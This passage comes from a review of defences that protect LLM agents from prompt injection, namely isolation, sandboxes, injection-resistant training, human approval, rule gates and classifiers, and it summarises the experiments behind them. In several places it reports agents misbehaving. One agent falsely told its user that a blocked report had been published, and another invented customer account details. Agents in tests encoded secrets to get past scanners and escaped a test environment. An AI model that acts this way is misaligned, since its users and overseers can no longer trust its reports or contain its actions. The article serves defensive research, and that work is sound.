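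Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their CaMeL agents without security policies, and attack success still fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The protection came from limiting what the privileged model could read, with no check on its actions or scan of its text. Isolation is therefore a third kind of defence, which neither of Chhabra and colleagues' terms describes.

CaMeL keeps planted instructions from reaching the planning model, while Progent blocks the calls that result if such an instruction deceives the model. CaMeL's program is arguably also a policy, since it lists the calls the agent may make and excludes all others, and it looks similar to Progent's task-specific policies. However, a mistake in Progent's policy can let an attack through, while CaMeL is more likely to fail because some text has crossed a boundary, as it did between the coordinating and notification agents.

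*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* uses "isolation" much more broadly, defining a violation as any transfer that exceeds the trust, authority, capability or state that an interface permits. A payment above a spending cap would qualify, so governance would become a branch of isolation. This definition helps trace how an attack moves through a system, but it hides the difference between blocking a bad call and preventing the model from reading the text that would prompt that call.

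CaMeL is designed to use both isolation and policies. For the email assistant, isolation would protect the tax return, and a policy on payees would deal with the forged bill.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage after other defences have failed. It runs a program with access to only certain files, network addresses and computing resources. If the assistant's currency converter ran in a sandbox with no network connection, its hidden code couldn't send the user's invoices to its author, even if nobody noticed that the converter was malicious.

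A sandbox's protection depends on it having no flaws and the right settings. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first had to get out of their test environment. Even a perfect sandbox protects only what is outside it. The theft of the tax return uses the mailbox service, which the assistant must be able to reach, and the transfer takes place on the bank's computers. Blocking either service would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant's ordinary work.

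*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* rates sandboxes highly for containing agents that run code, but the ratings are qualitative and don't measure how many tasks sandboxing stops agents from completing. Only 3 of the 85 papers it reviews focused on such agents.

IsolateGPT's results come closest to measuring how much sandboxing reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. It runs each application in its own sandbox, and in Wen and colleagues' tests the agent completed only 6.3% of its tasks. That figure shouldn't be applied to sandboxes in general, because many of an assistant's tasks require moving information between applications, which IsolateGPT restricts. Putting a sandbox around a coding agent's programs wouldn't affect how the agent reads and plans.

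### Training the model: StruQ and SecAlign

Developers can also train a model to distinguish instructions from data. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, then trains the model on examples in which the data contains planted instructions and the correct response ignores them. SecAlign uses preference training. Each input is paired with one response that follows the user and one that follows the planted text, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

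StruQ's separate parts resemble parameterised queries, but the model only learns to keep them separate, so neither training method can guarantee that it will. Kim and colleagues add that this kind of training addresses fairly simple conflicts, such as one between a user and a tool result. It helps less when one tool result contradicts another, because both are data, and it does not help against a forged bill, which contains no instruction.

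In the newer cases from *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, the same rate as against the undefended agent. A model trained specifically to resist injection can therefore be about as vulnerable as a recent general-purpose one. The result doesn't show that the training had no effect, because the SecAlign model and the undefended agent may be built on different underlying models.

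The main advantage of training a model to resist injection is that, once training is finished, the agent needs no second model, labels or extra steps. Companies now train their own models this way, and the large improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without added safeguards suggests that better models can do a lot to resist injection. But someone who uses another company's model has to accept whatever training it received. Wang and colleagues found four defences that require replacing the agent's model.

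### Asking a person

Human approval guarantees that certain actions happen only with someone's agreement, provided the agent can't bypass the request. CaMeL and FIDES use it as a fallback when an action violates their policies. Of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' survey, 10 depend on the user for some decisions, such as writing a policy or authorising a data transfer.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* rates human approval as the most effective of its six categories and among the least scalable. The effectiveness rating seems too high for everyday use, given that Anthropic's users approve 93% of requests, but it is more plausible for rare and serious decisions. The paper also notes that reviewers may overlook subtle changes in an agent's reasoning. None of these surveys measures how many tasks people abandon, or how many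 attacks they approve, when an agent asks for approval too often.

Kim and colleagues identify three choices that affect how well user approval works: which actions need it, what information the user sees, and how often the agent requests it. All three coding agents they examined request approval, while none of the three web agents does. Coding agents typically request it before running commands, deleting files or working outside the current project.

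To reduce the number of requests, many programs offer an "always allow" button, which turns a single decision into a permanent rule. Kim and colleagues also describe a system that learns from the user's past answers and predicts the next one. A classifier then makes some of the decisions, and it will sometimes allow harmful actions or block safe ones.

The information in an approval request may matter more than how often the request appears. A request that reads "Pay £60 to the electricity company?" gives the user no reason to refuse a forged bill. If it showed the account number from an earlier bill beside the new one, the user could easily compare them.

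## Tests of both kinds on the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from separate tests, where rules face one set of attacks and classifiers another. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested both kinds of enforcement on the same tasks, with the same attacks and scoring. Three other studies from 2026 make narrower comparisons that help explain why blocking bad actions doesn't always lead to safe, finished work.

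### Thirteen tasks with planted instructions

Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools, some of which send email, change configurations or adjust industrial equipment. In each task, the agent reads something that contains a planted instruction. The agent ran on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. With each model, they tested every defence on 156 attacks and 78 ordinary tasks, and a fixed program checked whether any unauthorised action had taken effect.

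Some defences work on text. A warning in the prompt tells the model to ignore planted instructions, spotlighting marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request, and a detector uses the same model to classify the text. The others are gates that check tool calls against rules. The simplest gate allows only listed tools, and a stricter one also checks arguments. The strictest allows only the calls that the user's request authorises and limits where confidential data can go.

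| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (1.5B, 7B) | Ordinary tasks completed (1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 86% | 50%, 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65%, 55% | 59%, 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42%, 40% | 54%, 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10%, 0% | 37%, 100% |
| Allowed tools only | 42%, 67% | 78%, 99% |
| Argument checks | 9%, 22% | 68%, 95% |
| Strictest gate | 1%, 8% | 71%, 99% |
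| Strictest gate, spotlighting and detector | 0%, 0% | 44%, 100% |

Neither kind of enforcement did better with both models. With the 1.5B model, the strictest gate let through 2 of 156 attacks, far fewer than the detector. With the 7B model, the gate let through 12 and the detector none. The detector's result depends more on the attacks staying the same, since Munirathinam got past his own detector by rewording them.

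The experiment also gave the gate a nearly perfect policy, which a real gate may lack. The gate's permissions matched the list that the scoring program used to decide what was authorised. In a simulation where each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing, the average harm from a fully compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

Surprisingly, the strictest gate raised the 1.5B model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 50% to 71%. Without a gate, this model made unauthorised calls of its own in 40% of these tasks, and blocking them seems to have kept it on task. The 7B model made no such calls, and its completion rate didn't change.

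### Why the set of attacks stayed fixed while the rate moved

All 14 attacks that passed the strictest gate came from one task, in which the agent writes a report on a pressure reading and the attacker plants an instruction to falsify the report. The gate can confirm that the user asked for a report, but not that the report is true. The email assistant is vulnerable to the same kind of in-policy attack if the user asks it to tell her accountant what she paid and a planted instruction makes it give the wrong sum.

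With 156 attacks spread evenly over 13 tasks, each task accounts for 12. The 7B model falsified the report all 12 times and the 1.5B model only twice. More generally, let *A* be the set of attacks that the policy allows, *N* the number of equally common attacks in the test, and *pₐ* the chance that the model carries out attack *a*. The attack success rate is then

(1/*N*) Σ *pₐ*, summed over every *a* in *A*.

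The gate determines *A*, while the model and the attacker's wording determine *pₐ*. Here *A* has one member and *N* is 13, so the success rate can't exceed 1/13, or 7.7%. The 7B model had already reached that limit. For the 1.5B model, Aljumaily and colleagues estimated the success rate of an attacker who chose the most effective wording and kept trying. It rose from 4% with one attempt to 8% with ten, which is the same limit after rounding. With only the warning in the prompt, the same attacker's success rate would rise from 67% to 91%, and nothing in that defence prevents it from rising further.

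The ceiling applies only to the attacks in the test. In a separate simulation, a compromised model tried every attack in the researchers' library and succeeded in 23.1% of cases, or 3 of the 13 tasks, with the strictest gate in place. None of these attacks used the most dangerous tools.

Aljumaily and colleagues also used simulation to test what a guardrail adds to the gate. Spotlighting and a detector reduced the success of single attacks from 3.9% to 0.3%, but the compromised model still succeeded 23.1% of the time. The 23.1% figure follows almost directly from the simulation's assumption that a compromised model always obeys the attacker, whatever the guardrail does. In the runs with real models, the combined defence stopped all 312 attacks. The claim that a guardrail leaves the worst case unchanged is therefore a sound argument about attackers who get past it, but no experiment with a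 real model has confirmed it.

The simulation also wrongly assumed that stronger attacks would always work better. When the researchers tried six kinds of attack on the 1.5B model, obedience peaked at 50% for the third kind and fell to 4% for the fourth, which was supposed to be stronger.

### Telling the agent the policy or training a guard

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares including a written policy in the agent's instructions with using a separate classifier trained to enforce policies. Its test, PolicyGym, covers ten kinds of rule, such as limits on amounts, prohibited hours and access only to one's own records. Every violation uses a tool that the policy permits, for example to transfer more than the limit, so a list of allowed tools would catch none of them.

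The main test has 1,070 cases, half of them violations. A smaller test has 304 cases from groups of simulated environments that the guard's training didn't include. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and the trained guard was based on Qwen3 14B, an open-weight model.

| Arrangement | Violations that went through (main, smaller test) | Harmless requests refused or blocked (main, smaller test) |
|---|---|---|
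| Agent not told the policy | 98.5%, 99.3% | 0%, 0% |
| Agent told the policy | 14.8%, 13.2% | 8.8%, 9.2% |
| Agent not told the policy, with untrained guard | 19.6%, 17.1% | 3.6%, 2.0% |
| Agent not told the policy, with trained guard | 8.2%, 7.9% | 7.5%, 5.9% |

The figures of about 15% and 8% come from alternative setups. The guard judged calls from an agent that hadn't been told the policy, so the results don't show how well the two methods would work together. The 98.5% is high partly because Shang and colleagues built the violating cases from calls that such an agent had made.

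Training more than halved the guard's misses but doubled its false blocks in the main test. The guard also did poorly on VIOLA, a collection of recordings from multi-agent systems. It missed violations in 18.8% of the recordings that contained them and blocked something in 12 of the 18 harmless ones. The recordings average about 15 calls, and a single false alarm counted against the guard.

Shang and colleagues didn't compare the guard with ordinary rule checks, although they used such checks to help build the test. They recommend a trained guard for policies that exist only in prose and say that developers can still use complete executable checks where they have them. A program can enforce the email assistant's £200 limit by comparing two numbers, which would be more reliable than using a guard that misses 8% of violations.

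### What the classifiers missed in a coding agent

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a coding agent that has to upload status reports to an approved service. The agent runs in a sandbox without network access, so a program outside the sandbox, called a mediator, sends approved requests. A planted instruction tells the agent to include a file of secrets in its report.

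The agent used a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 8 billion parameters, running on a local computer. Singh and Srinivasa recorded what arrived at the service and which files changed, without relying on the defences' own logs. Their two main experiments had 110 and 300 runs:

| Defence | Harmful attack runs (first, second experiment) | Ordinary tasks completed (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
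| None | 7 of 14, 12 of 36 | 8 of 8, 24 of 24 |
| Rules on tool calls | 2 of 14, 6 of 36 | 8 of 8, 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14, 0 of 36 | 6 of 8, 12 of 24 |
| Rules, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14, 4 of 36 | 8 of 8, 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secret lines | 0 of 14, 2 of 36 | 8 of 8, 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator allowed the legitimate uploads, but it also let the secrets through because its rules approved the destination without checking the contents. Adding a search for complete lines from the secrets file stopped the leaks in the first experiment. In the second, the agent twice sent a secret value without the label at the start of its line, so the search missed it.

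#### Scanners for planted text

The researchers also tested PromptGuard 2 and a classifier from the security company Protect AI on the planted instructions. Neither flagged any of the 19 sets of task files containing an attack, although both flagged three openly worded jailbreaks. The classifiers processed only the first 512 tokens of each set, which weakens the result because the planted text may have come later in some of them.

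A live test avoided part of this problem. Singh and Srinivasa put PromptGuard 2 between the tools and the agent in an adapted version of *AgentDojo*'s banking environment. It scanned 26 tool results and allowed all of them, including eight messages with planted instructions. In all four runs where the agent read those instructions, it transferred money to the attacker, as it had without the scanner. But Dantas and colleagues report that LlamaFirewall, the larger system that includes PromptGuard 2, reduced attack success on *AgentDojo* by 90%, to 1.75%. LlamaFirewall also audits the agent's reasoning and checks the code it writes, and neither part was active in the banking test.

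#### Scanners for outgoing calls

Another experiment used SafeAgents, a product that inspects tool calls with a scanner and sends some suspicious ones to a language model to judge. In both attacks where the agent encoded the secrets file before sending it, the scanner found nothing suspicious, so the judging model never received the call and the entire file was delivered.

The judging model also failed to produce a readable verdict in 12 of the 18 cases it received. SafeAgents treated these failures as refusals and didn't run the calls, so counting only blocked calls would credit the model with 12 judgements it never made. When the researchers replayed the cases, the model used up its 256-token allowance before finishing. With an allowance of 2,048 tokens, it recommended blocking all 18.

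#### A rule for the contents

Singh and Srinivasa then had the mediator accept only an exact public message. This rule blocked both encoded attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports. In those reports, the agent had typed a backslash and the letter *n* where the rule required a line break. After each refusal, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A revised rule accepted either form, which let both legitimate reports through and still blocked both attacks. The revised rule worked because the permitted message was fixed. A rule for free-form status reports would be much harder to write.

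#### What the measurements cannot show

Singh and Srinivasa are cautious about these numbers because they ran each combination of task and defence only twice, with one model and attacks that didn't adapt. Finding no harm in 14 runs is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to 19%, and finding none in two runs is compatible with a rate of up to 78%. These upper limits apply only to tasks like the ones tested, which the researchers wrote themselves.

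A zero also means little if the attack didn't work without a defence, as happened in several of their scenarios. In another experiment, their own measuring program missed three encoded leaks, which they found later by decoding the saved messages. They don't claim that their results measure how well SafeAgents or any other product works in general.

### The verifier tax

An agent that never completes a violation may still fail to do its job. If a gate stops the email assistant from paying an unconfirmed account, the electricity bill stays unpaid until the assistant asks the user to confirm the account or finds a confirmed one. Dantas and colleagues call this gap between preventing violations and completing tasks the verifier tax.

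They took the term from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), where it means the extra conversation and computing that a verifier requires. In that paper's experiment, each task took 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with a verifier. The experiment used τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline or shop customer under a written policy. For example, the agent must verify the customer's identity before changing an order and get her explicit agreement before an irreversible transaction.

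Sah and colleagues tested 165 tasks, three designs and two open-weight models, for a total of 2,970 runs. In one design, the agent acted without a check. The other two added a planning step and a verifier, which was the same language model with different instructions, and in one of these the verifier also received the safety rules. The table compares the agent without a check and the agent whose verifier had the rules. "Safely" means without any recorded violation:

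| Model and task | Completed without a verifier | Completed safely without a verifier | Completed with a verifier | Completed safely with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4 9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was close to zero even without the verifier, so the verifier can't have caused the low rate. If anything, it helped GLM-4 slightly on the airline tasks. The table is better evidence that these two models couldn't complete the tasks within the policy than that enforcement made them worse.

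Most of the recorded violations involved invented information. In one shop task, the simulated customer hesitated to give her details, and the agent looked up an account under "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted this, and the task counted as a success. Dantas and colleagues explain such inventions as attempts to get around a block, but this one occurred in the design without a verifier, where nothing had been blocked.

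The experiment's best-known figure, that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations, is also hard to interpret. Sah and colleagues define it as a share of proposed calls in one place and describe it as a share of runs in another. The figure comes from GPT-OSS's shop tasks, where about 72 of 345 runs with the rule-equipped verifier still reached their goal through a violation.

A verifier can detect that a call breaks the policy even when the agent can't find a permitted way to reach the same goal. Sah and colleagues found that agents rarely recovered from a rejection, and that more retries would hardly have helped. In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, and only one of those runs succeeded.

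They suggest, but didn't test, a rule that rejects any identifier that didn't appear earlier in the session. Ordinary software could enforce this rule exactly, which a verifier that only reads text can't do. Dantas and colleagues describe another remedy, Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one as the model writes it. Agent-C raised task completion in its own tests. Dantas and colleagues grade the evidence for the verifier tax at their lowest level of certainty. In two other benchmarks, agents also often failed to complete tasks safely, though neither benchmark measured the effect of blocking.

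### Why the results are hard to compare

These studies report similar-looking percentages that count different things. Aljumaily and colleagues count attacks that achieve a planted goal, while Shang and colleagues count cases in which at least one forbidden call runs before a block. Sah and colleagues' study had no attacker. If the email assistant invented an account number for the electricity company and the bank rejected it, Shang and colleagues' measure could count a violation even though no attacker would have gained anything.

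Most of the agents also ran on small models that were much easier to mislead than the best current ones. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 3.7% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test. The attacks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a defence that stops most attacks on a weak model may add little to a model that already resists nearly all of them. Shang and colleagues used a stronger agent, but their guard judged a fixed list of the agent's calls.

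Tests with fixed attacks miss weaknesses in rules as well as in classifiers. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote a careless and a careful version of their argument checks. In tests with real models, the two performed almost identically. Attacks on the smaller model succeeded 10% of the time with the careless version and 9% with the careful one, and attacks on the larger model succeeded 21% and 22% of the time. But when the researchers tried 33 variants of the attacks, such as misleading web addresses and disguised file paths, the careless version let through 18 and the careful one 6.

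The studies also differ in how they treat blocked agents. Sah and colleagues let the agent revise a rejected call up to three times and then ran the last version anyway, though this happened in few runs. Singh and Srinivasa's agent gave up and reported success. In PolicyGym, the agent never learns that the guard has blocked it, so it can't try something else. How a study treats blocked agents can change the result a great deal, as in Ray's reruns of *AgentDojo*, where some blocked agents fell for attacks they had otherwise avoided.

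### Using rules and classifiers together

Aljumaily and colleagues recommend putting the firm limits in a gate and using classifiers to reduce the number of attacks that reach it. For the email assistant, a rule would restrict payments to confirmed accounts, and a scanner would remove many planted instructions before the model read them. If the scanner missed one, the rule would still apply. The scanner would also give some protection against attacks the rule does not cover, such as an instruction to misreport a payment to the accountant.

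Combining the two can make an agent complete fewer ordinary tasks than using either one alone. On the 1.5B model, the full combination stopped every attack, but the agent completed 44% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 71% with the gate alone. The 7B model had no such drop. A developer therefore needs to test the combination on the model the agent will use.

People can review actions that neither rules nor classifiers can settle. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, asking a person to approve consequential actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced a compromised model's success behind the gate from 23.1% to 8.7%. This required about one question for every two ordinary tasks. Without a gate, the compromised model kept submitting requests until the reviewer made a mistake, and it eventually carried out a severe action every time. Automatically refusing every request after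 the first in a task reduced that rate from 100% to 17.3%. The reviewer's error rates are assumed, so these figures are better evidence for limiting approval requests than for how much a limit would help.

Official guidance supports parts of this arrangement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included attacks like prompt injection in its 2025 catalogue of threats to machine learning. Two of its older documents are more relevant to enforcement, though they weren't written for AI agents. In its 2020 description of "zero trust", NIST says a system shouldn't trust a user or program merely because of its network location, which fits a gate that checks every call the model proposes. Its 2023 guide to securing industrial equipment requires security controls to be compatible with the equipment's performance, reliability and safety needs, so a gate that blocks most ordinary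 calls would be unsuitable there even if it stopped every attack.

Aljumaily and colleagues turn these principles into a design for agents that work near industrial equipment. Rules would set the permitted tools for each task, limit the values the agent can send to a machine, and close outgoing channels after the agent reads confidential data. A person would review the contents of reports, with a fixed limit on approval requests. The researchers haven't tested this design on a working industrial system.
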